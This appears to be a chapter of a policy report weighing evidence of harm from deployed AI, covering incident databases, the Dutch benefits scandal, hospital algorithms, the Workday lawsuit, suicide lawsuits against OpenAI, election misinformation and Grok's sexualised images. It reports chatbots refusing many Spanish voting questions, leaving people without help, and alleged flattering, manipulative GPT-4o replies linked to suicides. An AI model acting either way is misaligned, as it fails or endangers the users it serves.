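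A chatbot's shocking reply to an American user is likely to be recorded as an incident, because the user can post it online and everyone can see that AI wrote it. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model that penalises people from certain postcodes in a country where few speak English. The applicants don't know why the bank refused them, none can afford to sue, and the bank may replace the model before anyone notices the pattern. The small share of wrongful refusals among recorded incidents is therefore weak evidence that such refusals are rare.

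The databases also overcount some harms. The OECD monitor's software treats articles published more than four days apart as separate events, so one death can produce several entries as lawsuits and commentary follow. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases of chatbots and self-harm in 2025 and found 77 entries. After they removed duplicates and general articles, three individual cases remained.

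The number of people affected can also vary widely between entries. In one AIID incident, someone used an AI image of a missing puppy to scam a Florida couple out of money. In another single incident, automated moderation on the chat platform Discord reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake. Automated moderation is a routine, mass-market use of AI, the kind where aggregate harm is most likely, and counting entries makes such harm look small.

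The choice of database also affects how common a harm appears to be. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examines 1,331 incidents in which AI harmed or endangered children. Of these, 1,143 came from the OECD's monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and only 47 from the AIID. A researcher who used the AIID alone could easily have concluded that harm to children was a minor problem.

Compulsory reporting would fix some of this, but existing laws cover little of the market. The AI Act requires serious incident reports for high-risk systems and for the general-purpose models it considers a systemic risk. The authorities that receive these reports do not have to publish them. California's law, and New York's from 2027, apply only to a handful of frontier developers. Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that required incident reports as of May 2026. These laws should improve the evidence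 about systems that lawmakers already consider dangerous. No one will have to report harm from minimal-risk systems, so the evidence about them will still depend on what journalists notice and what the people affected can find out.

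## Investigations and trials of narrow systems that decide about people

Incident databases depend largely on what journalists notice. Regulators, courts and medical researchers can examine a single system much more closely, and some of their investigations give reason to be concerned about more than the most capable models. Software that is simple by 2026 standards can do severe harm if it helps decide who gets money, medical care or a job.

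Investigators have found serious faults in three such systems, one at the Dutch tax authority and two in American hospitals. A lawsuit against Workday, an American company that sells hiring software, makes related allegations, but no court has ruled on whether they are true. A mistake in detecting breast cancer can be fatal, but software that helps doctors detect it did well in a large Swedish trial.

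### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents can claim back part of the cost of childcare from the tax authority. From 2013 the authority used a "risk classification model" to score claims by how likely they were to be inaccurate. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the model used a few dozen indicators and learned from examples of correct and incorrect claims. An official then reviewed the claims with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that this official received no explanation for a high score.

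Nationality was one of the indicators, although a foreign passport has no bearing on whether a parent may claim the benefit. The Dutch privacy regulator called the authority's handling of nationality data "unlawful, discriminatory, and therefore improper", as NL Times reported in *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020).

Models trained on past checks can also repeat officials' habits in choosing whom to check. Suppose two groups of 1,000 parents file one claim per parent, and 5 percent of the claims in each group contain errors. If officials check 10 percent of the claims in one group and 40 percent in the other, they will find about 5 errors in the first and 20 in the second. A model that treats every unchecked claim as correct will estimate that the second group makes four times as many errors. A model trained only on checked claims avoids this particular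 mistake, so the size of the problem depends on how an authority chooses its training examples.

The model only selected claims for review, and the worst of the harm came from what officials did next. They often demanded the whole benefit back because of a small mistake, such as a missing signature. Tens of thousands of parents were falsely accused of fraud and told to repay thousands of euros, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). That figure covers the whole scandal, including parents the model did not select. The authority also used nationality data separately, to look for organised fraud.

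A daycare centre in Almere and a childminding agency in Eindhoven raised the alarm with the regulator. The daycare centre had noticed that half of its parents had lost the benefit, and that almost all of them had foreign backgrounds. The agency had noticed that a tax official was keeping records of parents with two nationalities. Dutch News' *Tax office accused of racial profiling in daycare fraud investigations* (2019) reports that two news organisations then made the investigation public. The tax authority at first denied having a register of dual nationals. The regulator's chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, said the authority had misled his staff several times.

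The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and the regulator later fined the tax authority €2.75 million. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the authority said it stopped using the nationality data in the model in October 2018 and deleted the data on dual nationality by mid-2020. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2024 that the same thing could happen again. It blamed politicians who wanted tougher enforcement, laws that left officials little room for judgement, and courts that upheld harsh decisions. BTW Media notes that the inquiry did not attribute the scandal to a single technical cause, and that compensation for the families is still incomplete. In May 2026 a commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, NL Times reported.

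The scandal is strong evidence that a simple model can contribute to severe harm. It is less clear how much of that harm a better model would have prevented, because the same officials would have applied the same laws to any parent it selected.

### Cost as a stand-in for illness

Many American hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as a dedicated nurse and easier access to appointments. To choose patients, one large hospital used commercial software that predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year. Patients with scores in the top 3 percent qualified automatically, and doctors considered others with fairly high scores.

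*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared these scores with the medical records of about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The software predicted costs about equally well for both groups. The error was treating cost as a measure of illness. Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had poorer access to care.

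Suppose two patients have the same four illnesses. One sees specialists often and receives care that costs $10,000 a year. The other struggles to get time off work for appointments and receives care that costs $8,200. Software that uses predicted cost to measure need will rank the first patient as needing more help, even if it predicts both costs perfectly.

Black patients had 26 percent more chronic illnesses than white patients at the score where patients qualified automatically. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that if the hospital had applied the same standard of sickness to both groups, Black patients would have made up 47 percent of those who qualified automatically, instead of 18 percent. The software did not use race, so deleting a sensitive category from the data, as the Dutch authority did, would not have helped.

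The industry estimated at the time that such tools were applied to about 200 million Americans a year. That figure covers many products, and most of these people were too healthy to qualify for extra help under any formula. Obermeyer and colleagues measured who was offered help, not how many people became sicker or died without it.

Patients could hardly have discovered the problem, because finding it required comparing the scores of thousands of people with their health. After finding it, the researchers worked with the software's maker on a simple, partial remedy: predicting a mixture of cost and health instead of cost alone. In national data on 3.7 million patients, this change removed 84 percent of the excess illness among Black patients compared with white patients who had the same score.

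The 2019 paper does not show how many hospitals adopted the change, and its figures describe software that is now more than ten years old. In 2024, a new federal rule gave hospitals and insurers that receive federal money until May 2025 to start making reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination in such tools.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can quickly become fatal, so an early warning could save lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, whose software holds patient records for many American hospitals, released a model that scored patients' risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model was a form of regression, which gives each fact about a patient, such as age or a test result, a fixed weight and adds up the weighted values.

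Researchers usually judge such a model by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. Epic reported values between 0.76 and 0.83. In 2021, Andrew Wong and others at the University of Michigan tested the model on about 38,000 hospital stays and found an AUROC of 0.63. At the alert level they studied, the model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis, yet raised an alert in 18 percent of all stays.

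Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Much of the disagreement was about how to define sepsis. Epic had relied on hospital billing codes, while the Michigan team used signs of infection and organ failure. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's analysis was not wrong on its own terms but calls the company's definition imprecise and not the one that matters to patients. The model also counted antibiotics as a sign of sepsis, but doctors who prescribe them already suspect an infection, so an alert at that point may tell them little.

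The Michigan study did not measure how many deaths the model caused. Doctors could still recognise sepsis without an alert, so a patient the model missed was not necessarily worse off than in a hospital without it. The model could have done harm by falsely reassuring staff or by sending so many false alarms that they ignored the real ones. The study is therefore stronger evidence that a widely used product was ineffective than that it was dangerous.

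In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can adjust to their own patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version at the same sites. They found no sign that it worked disproportionately badly for any age, sex, racial or ethnic group.

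Even the better model raises many false alarms, because sepsis is rare. At the University of Michigan, 4.1 percent of the visits in the analysis involved sepsis. Wong and colleagues set the alert level so that the model caught 60 percent of these cases, and at that level it also flagged 17 percent of the other patients. In 10,000 visits this gives:

true alerts = 410 × 0.60 = 246

false alerts = 9,590 × 0.17 ≈ 1,630

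Only about 13 percent of the patients the model flagged had sepsis, and it missed 164 other patients who had it. The analysis excludes 30 percent of Michigan's sepsis cases because those patients became ill within an hour of arriving, before the blood test the model needs.

By August 2025, four years after the Michigan study and nearly three years after Epic released the new version, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 organisations were still using the old one, for unknown reasons. These tests do not show whether the new version saves lives, because Wong and colleagues measured its accuracy and not its effect on deaths.

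### The lawsuit against Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software since 2017 and that every employer rejected him. He sued Workday in February 2023 and alleges that the company's AI disadvantages Black applicants, women, people over 40 and people with disabilities.

Candidate Skills Match, the best-documented of the tools, extracts skills from a job advertisement and an applicant's CV, compares the two, and shows the employer a result such as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". The lawsuit also challenges Spotlight, which measures how well an application fits the job, and Fetch, which finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday says that each customer decides whether to turn these tools on, and that employers make every decision to reject an applicant.

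The plaintiffs say the error arises in a similar way to the one in the Dutch case. They allege that Workday trains its AI on data about employers' existing staff, so a company that has mostly hired young white men will get recommendations for more of them. They also allege that the software can penalise signs of disability or illness, such as employment gaps. Workday denies both claims. It says that its tools assess only qualifications and that it tests the tools for harm to protected groups.

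The court has not yet decided who is right. Judge Rita Lin has rejected the claim that Workday meant to discriminate but has let the case proceed on "disparate impact", meaning that a seemingly neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) allowed Mobley to notify other applicants over 40 and invite them to join the age claim. At that stage the plaintiffs needed only plausible allegations, a standard that Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) calls a "low bar". In June 2026 Lin also let claims under California law and federal disability law proceed.

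More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. The number of people the tools have affected is unknown, and the two sides' filings suggest very different answers. The plaintiffs cite a Workday witness who said that applicants submitted more than 356 million applications through the company's recruiting software in 2024, and that employers made more than 27 million offers (*Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, radio station Columbus' BIN 1230, 2026). These figures cover all applications through the software, including those to employers that had turned the AI tools off.

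The same figures give a rough idea of how surprising Mobley's record is. About 7.6 percent of applications led to an offer. If every application independently had that chance, the probability of 100 failures in a row would be 0.924^100, or about 1 in 2,700. Long runs of failure must be more common than this, because applicants differ in their qualifications and the jobs they choose. Even at 1 in 2,700, about 370 of every million people who sent 100 applications would fail every time. People with such records are also the most likely to sue. A long run of rejections is a good reason to investigate the software, but it can't show that the software caused them.

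Workday made a similar point in November 2026, when it asked the court to stop the applicants from suing as a group. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of its filings, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that for most of the 15,000 applicants, there is no evidence that its AI ever scored them. The applicants' statements cover 112 employers that had turned on one of the disputed tools and nearly 500 that had not. Workday says applicants report the same rejections or silence from both groups of employers.

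This weakens any argument from the rejections alone. But it does not show that the software is fair to older applicants, because most people who joined the case had been rejected, whatever tools the employers used. A proper test would compare the scores of older and younger applicants with similar qualifications. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data the company handed over does not include it.

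The judge will hear both sides on 9 March 2027. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports few lawsuits over hiring software, although most large American employers use it. Experts suggest that such cases are complicated to bring, and that many applicants don't know an employer has used AI.

### A high-risk use that did well

Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 to regular breast X-rays, and two radiologists normally read each set of images. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could take over some of this work. Between April 2021 and December 2022, its researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to normal screening or screening with AI. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The software also marked suspicious areas on the images.

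The trial's main measure was the number of "interval cancers", which doctors diagnose after a screening that found nothing and before the next one is due. Interval cancers tend to be aggressive, and some are cancers that the screening missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) gives the final results. The figures for cancers found at screening come from an earlier analysis of the same trial.

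| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers decided in advance that AI would pass if it was unlikely to raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20 percent. The rate was 12 percent lower with AI, with a plausible range from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. The AI therefore passed, but the trial did not show that it reduces interval cancers, because a difference this size could easily be due to chance. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists' reading work also fell by 44 percent.

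The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant but needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The published percentages imply about 338 ÷ (338 + 82) with AI and 262 ÷ (262 + 93) without it. Screening with AI found about 76 more cancers, while interval cancers fell by only 11. Some of the other 65 or so may be cancers that the next screening would have caught, or that would never have made the woman ill. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a paper by an expert panel, argues that most of the gain is real because the additional cancers were mainly small invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes. Only a longer study could show whether screening with AI reduces deaths.

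Even on a cautious reading, the software did at least as well as the normal method with much less work for doctors, and many Swedish regions have begun to use it. Yet as a medical device, this kind of software would normally be classed as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, because the class reflects how badly a failure could harm a woman rather than how likely it is.

Unlike most of the other investigations, the trial also measured how people fare without the AI. Normal screening missed cancers too, and avoiding the software would not have prevented that harm. Human recruiters also discriminate, so a fair estimate of the harm from a hiring tool would count only the good candidates it rejects whom recruiters would have accepted, and subtract any good candidates it accepts whom recruiters would have rejected.

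### Errors repeated at scale

The three systems with established faults were not powerful AI. Two of them did reasonably well at a task slightly different from the one their users cared about. The health software predicted cost instead of illness, and Epic tested its model against billing codes instead of patients' symptoms. A more capable model given the same target would have made the same mistake.

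Hardly anyone affected had asked for the software or could challenge it. A parent could appeal against a demand for money, but could not easily contest a score that even the official could not explain. A patient could not complain about being left out of a programme that nobody had told them about. But secrecy alone does not make a system harmful. Women in the Swedish trial also noticed no difference in their examination, and they were safe because researchers were checking the results.

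A person also made the final decision in most of these systems, at least officially. Dutch officials reviewed the claims, doctors responded to the sepsis alerts, and Workday says recruiters choose whom to reject. The US government's "principal basis" test for high-impact AI might therefore not have covered some of them.

Wide use makes such errors worse. A flawed model repeats its error for every similar person in every office that uses it, while a prejudiced official can mistreat only the people whose cases they handle. Someone harmed by the model may face the same software when they apply elsewhere. Wide use can also make errors easier to correct. For example, one change to the health software removed most of the measured bias. But users have to install a correction for it to help, and many hospitals kept Epic's old model.

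These cases support concentrating on high-impact uses, since supporters of that approach want to check decisions about benefits, care and jobs. They are also strong evidence against looking only at the most capable models. None of these systems was close to the frontier of AI or could have caused the kind of catastrophe that Anthropic's first safety policy described, yet tens of thousands of Dutch families suffered severe harm.

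### Selected cases and the average system

Neither the Dutch model nor the Swedish product was chosen at random. Investigators looked into the Dutch model because someone suspected it of doing harm, and the Swedish researchers tested a product they had reason to think would help. Four systems with problems therefore can't show how common such problems are, since they could be four out of ten or four out of ten thousand.

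The famous case of Epic's first sepsis model can mislead people about how inflated the company's figures for its other models are. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combines outside tests of several Epic models. The sepsis model's combined AUROC was 0.65, far below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. For a model that predicts which patients will soon return to hospital, it was 0.70, close to Epic's reported 0.73.

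Averages can also mislead a hospital by hiding how much a model's performance varies from one hospital to another. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the old sepsis model produced results from 0.47, slightly worse than a coin toss, to 0.83. The model could therefore be useful in one hospital and useless in another, and each hospital would have to test it on its own patients to find out. Wong and colleagues note that hospitals commonly skip this step.

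To learn how often high-stakes systems harm people, investigators would have to pick systems at random from a full list and give each one the scrutiny that the Dutch model received only after a scandal. They would also need data that companies and agencies often don't collect or won't release, such as the ages of rejected applicants.

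## Studies of chatbots and image tools used by millions

The hospital and benefits software did harm because it influenced serious decisions about people. A general chatbot usually makes no such decisions, and it normally falls into the AI Act's transparency class. One objection to focusing on high-stakes uses is that a chatbot can still do a lot of harm in total because so many people use it.

In an invented example, a chatbot has 500 million users and seriously harms one in a million of them each year, while a government's benefits model scores 50,000 people a year and wrongs 2 percent of them.

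chatbot: 0.000001 × 500,000,000 = 500 people a year

benefits model: 0.02 × 50,000 = 1,000 people a year

The benefits model is 20,000 times as dangerous to each person as the chatbot, but it harms only twice as many people. If inspectors could halve the harm from only one of them, they should choose the benefits model. They should put the chatbot ahead of a smaller benefits model that makes the same share of errors among 5,000 people, because that model harms only 100 of them. Inspectors can therefore accept the objection and still concentrate on a few systems, provided they choose those systems by expected harm and not by legal class.

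### Signs of suicidal intent among ChatGPT users

No one has measured the real rate that the hypothetical one in a million stands for. The best-known figure comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates that 0.15 percent of weekly ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 700 million weekly users, that would be about a million people. Mengesha and colleagues applied the same percentage to all chatbots. OpenAI also estimates that 0.07 percent of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The two groups overlap, so adding the percentages would count some people twice.

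The 0.15 percent is an estimate of the share of users who may be in danger, not the share ChatGPT has harmed. Some of them may not be in danger, because OpenAI accepts some false alarms from its detection system in order to miss fewer real cases. Suppose 1,000 of every million users are really at risk and the system finds them all, but also wrongly flags 0.05 percent of the others. It then flags about 1,500 people, or 0.15 percent, a third of them by mistake.

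Many of the rest would have been in distress without ChatGPT. The harm that a chatbot causes depends on a comparison:

additional harm = people at risk × (chance of harm with the chatbot − chance without it)

Suppose a million users are at risk, and 1 percent of them would attempt suicide within a year without chatbots. Chatbots would cause 1,000 additional attempts if they raised that rate to 1.1 percent, and prevent 1,000 if they lowered it to 0.9 percent. OpenAI's figure could be the same in both cases.

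National statistics probably couldn't settle the question either. Suppose 50,000 of the invented chatbot's users, or 10 in every 100,000, die by suicide each year for reasons unrelated to it. If the chatbot caused another 500 deaths, the total would rise by 1 percent, which normal yearly variation could easily hide.

OpenAI also estimates that an update to its GPT-5 model cut the rate of ChatGPT replies that fall short of its guidelines on suicide and self-harm by 65 percent in real use. On a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, the updated model followed the guidelines in 91 percent of cases, compared with 77 percent for the previous version. If the 65 percent estimate is right, the number of conversations about suicide would have to nearly triple before the total number of poor replies returned to its old level.

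But OpenAI wrote the guidelines and did the measuring, and even experts often disagree about what a good reply is. Clinicians who rated replies about mental health agreed with each other only 71 to 77 percent of the time. The estimates are also more than a year old, and OpenAI warned that they could change significantly as its methods and users changed.

### Lawsuits over suicide and self-harm

A court can examine whether a chatbot's messages to one person contributed to their death. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old boy sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. That November, lawyers filed seven more suits in California on behalf of six adults and a boy, four of whom had died by suicide. The Japanese case tracker 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう (roughly, "Let's remember who did what"), which cites the Associated Press, lists all eight suits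 as ongoing.

The November plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released an earlier model, GPT-4o, too soon, despite internal warnings that it was psychologically manipulative and too eager to please. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it was reviewing them. In spring 2025, it had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o within days because the update made the model too flattering. If the allegations are true, everyone who used GPT-4o was exposed to the same flaw, though it may have been dangerous only to some of them.

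In 2026 a mother sued over her daughter's suicide, according to CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*. In October Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents some of the plaintiffs, announced three new suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) appears to cover the same case and reports a father's allegation that ChatGPT's dark philosophical discussions led to his son's death. By 1 December the case was one of 33 suits against OpenAI that the San Francisco Superior Court was handling together.

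On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI, accusing it of harming children and misleading their parents. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that the states filed separately but share the same lawyers, and that long passages of the complaints are identical. The eight suits are therefore closer to one accusation than to eight independent findings. Many of the claims resemble claims that states brought against Meta, which settled in August.

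All of these are allegations, and 33 suits aren't enough to calculate a rate of harm. The number of people harmed could be much higher, because a family can sue only if it finds the conversations and can get a lawyer. It could also be lower, because some of those who died might have died without ChatGPT. The suits are still a reason to investigate a product that faces few requirements under the AI Act's risk classes. They may also produce evidence that outsiders can't otherwise get, such as full chat histories and a company's internal warnings.

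### Wrong answers about voting

A chatbot's mistakes about elections are easier to measure, because a polling date is either right or wrong. Before the US midterms of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI products: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. The researchers took common questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions and asked them word for word. They collected more than 150,000 answers about 63 close races.

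Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that 13.9 percent of the answers about how to vote in a sample from October were outdated or wrong on some stated fact. Many of these errors would not have stopped anyone from voting, but 5.9 percent of the answers could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

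According to Gardner, about a third of Claude's answers on how to vote contained false or outdated information, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. All three products do the same task and would normally be in the same legal class, so a product's class is a poor guide to how often it misleads people.

*We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), a *Washington Post* test, also found frequent errors. Schaul and Duncan asked six chatbots for guides to the races at addresses in every US county. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that did not exist, and Claude listed local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office. The chatbots had often relied on websites whose false information seemed to be AI-generated. This is a small, real example of the feedback that Kasirzadeh describes, in which one AI system's error becomes another's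 input.

Companies had tried to prevent such errors. In *Election information and safeguards in 2026*, OpenAI announced a partnership with the nonprofit Democracy Works to show reliable voting information in ChatGPT. Yet in a test published in August by the States United Democracy Center, ChatGPT and Google's AI sent voters to their state's official election website less than half the time.

A chatbot that refuses to answer avoids errors but can leave people without help. In the nonprofit's test, 32 percent of voting questions in Spanish got a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14 percent of the same questions in English. Counting only false answers would miss this problem and give a perfect score to a chatbot that refused every question.

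Tests of answers can't show how many people lost their vote, because that depends on what voters do after reading the answers. If a million voters each asked one question and 5.9 percent of the answers were potentially misleading, 59,000 people would get such an answer. If one in 100 of them relied on it without checking and failed to vote as a result, 590 people would lose their vote. The one in 100 is an invented figure.

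### Sexualised images made with Grok

Between late December 2025 and mid-January 2026, users of the social network X could ask its built-in chatbot, Grok, to alter photographs of real people. Many asked it to undress women, and some asked it to undress children. Grok posted the results on X, so researchers could collect them and estimate how many there were.

The New York Times' *Musk's AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days* describes two of the estimates. The newspaper used one AI model to find images of women among 525,000 that Grok posted, and another to judge whether they were sexual. Journalists then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 images and scaled up the results.

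| | The New York Times | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the images show | Women | Men, women and children |
| Share sexualised | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated number | 1.8 million | More than 3 million |
| Of which children | Not estimated | About 23,000 |

AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) separately analyzed more than 20,000 images and found that 53 percent showed people in minimal clothing. The three results differ partly because the researchers counted different things, but all imply that making such images was one of Grok's main uses on X at the time.

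CCDH's estimate for children depends on 101 images in its sample. The arithmetic implies that Grok made about 4.6 million images in the 11 days:

101 ÷ 20,000 × 4,600,000 ≈ 23,000

The sample could easily have contained 80 or 120 such images by chance, which would give a total of roughly 18,000 or 28,000. Judging age from a picture adds uncertainty. But even 18,000 is a large number for 11 days. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29 percent of the images of children in the sample were still online on 15 January.

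The estimates count images rather than victims. One person may appear in many images, some adults may have consented, and some images may not show a real person. But if only one in ten of the 3 million images showed a real person who had not consented, that would still be 300,000 images. The New York Times (2026) reports that Grok's output over a few days exceeded whole collections of such fakes on other websites.

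X restricted the feature on 14 January, though Grok's separate app reportedly still undressed people in photographs. Regulators have moved more slowly. On 26 January, the European Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. According to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the investigation concerns whether X did this properly before adding Grok's functions. It was still open in early December.

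Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, also began an investigation in January. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that the investigation entered the decision phase in October. Citing Reuters, the article adds that Grok was found still making sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented. Ofcom disclosed new restrictions on Grok that month.

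The EU's ban on such tools took effect on 2 December 2026, more than ten months after X's first restriction. It covers child sexual abuse material and realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without their explicit consent. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular "nudification" websites were still accessible in the EU a day after the ban took effect. One day is too short to judge the ban, but moving a product to a stricter class doesn't remove it from the internet.

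Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, suggests that Europe needed to enforce its existing rule more than it needed a new one. X had published three annual risk reports under the DSA, and none of them assessed Grok. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material on X as a "low risk item". That rating is separate from Grok's class under the AI Act, but both laws rely on companies to assess their own products first.

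Someone who thinks most AI is low-risk could argue that Grok was an exception. Vergnolle argues that it lacked safeguards because the company had removed them or never built them, in the name of speed and edginess. Internal documents suggest that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, although the chatbot had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year. If better safeguards would have prevented most of the images, the risk came more from one company's choices than from image generators in general. This supports closer scrutiny of particular products, but it is a poor reason to treat the transparency class as safe.

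### When many firms use the same model

A model also affects more people when many firms build on it. Researchers call this shared reliance "algorithmic monoculture", after the practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can destroy. Its distinctive danger is that the same people may lose out at every firm that uses the model.

Suppose 1,000 qualified people each apply to the same ten employers. In one case, each employer uses its own method and wrongly rejects 20 percent of them, independently of the others. In the other, all ten use the same model, which wrongly rejects only 10 percent.

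| | Ten separate methods | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections in total | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| People whom all ten employers reject | Almost certainly none | 100 |

The shared model halves the number of mistakes but leaves 100 qualified people with no offers. Someone rejected by two employers can still work for one of the other eight, so ten rejections of one person do more harm than ten rejections spread over ten people. Separate audits of each employer would not reveal this harm, and would show that hiring had become more accurate.

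Real employers' hiring methods are never fully independent of one another, because human recruiters share prejudices. AI models also share errors, even when different companies make them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on two public sets of tests and a CV-screening task. In one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. On a question with four possible answers, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time.

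Models from the same company, or with the same design, tended to share more errors. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their makers and designs differed. Employers could therefore buy from competing suppliers and still reject many of the same people. The study doesn't show how often this happens in real hiring, where employers also differ in what they ask the models to look for and how much they rely on the answers.

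### Comparing harm with benefits and alternatives

Counts of bad answers leave out the good ones and don't show what people would have done without AI. Defenders of mass-market AI can reasonably ask for both kinds of evidence. For example, someone who asks a chatbot about an election might otherwise search the web and find an equally bad page.

*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports randomised trials in which 2,858 people in Britain researched political issues either by talking to an AI model or by searching the internet. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, by about the same amount. This is good evidence that chatbots don't generally leave voters worse informed than a search would.

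The trials are weaker evidence about voting rules because they tested knowledge of political issues, where one mistake may matter little, while a single wrong deadline can keep someone from voting. People who avoid chatbots may also now get an answer written by AI, since two of the seven products in the American test were AI features of Google Search.

A controlled study also found benefits for mental health. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) randomly gave 106 adults access to Therabot, a therapy chatbot, and put 104 others on a waiting list. All had symptoms of depression or anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. Among participants with depression, scores on a 27-point depression scale had fallen after four weeks by 6.1 points for those who used Therabot and by 2.6 points for those on the waiting list.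 Without the waiting list for comparison, the whole 6.1-point drop might have been attributed to the chatbot.

Therabot differs from ChatGPT, however, because its makers designed it for treatment, and staff reviewed its replies and contacted participants when it made a mistake. The trial was also far too small to rule out rare but serious harm. By the rule of three, even if none of the 106 users had been seriously harmed, the trial would exclude only rates of serious harm above about 3 percent. The hypothetical chatbot described at the start would harm 500 people at a rate of one in a million.

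A chatbot can greatly benefit its users on average and still contribute to a few deaths, and that benefit doesn't excuse a company that could easily have prevented them. Safeguards can also cause harm, for example by making the chatbot refuse people who need help, so a fair test of a safeguard is whether it prevents more harm than it causes. Applying that test requires data on both the harm prevented and the harm caused, which mostly only the companies have.

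Weighing benefits against harms is harder to defend when the benefits go to some people and the harms to others. A voter who gets a wrong date from a chatbot may have had many useful answers from it, but a woman whose photos strangers used Grok to digitally undress may never have used Grok herself.

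## Evidence on frontier models and on cheaper ones

The harms of chatbots and image tools can be severe, but they are not catastrophes of the kind that Anthropic's first safety policy described. People who worry about catastrophes expect them to come from frontier models, so they pay less attention to nearly all other deployed systems. In tests of hacking ability, the most dangerous abilities appear first in a few models from a few companies, which supports part of this view. But models that anyone can download catch up within months, and many ordinary products now run on frontier models.

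### Dangerous abilities appear first in a few models

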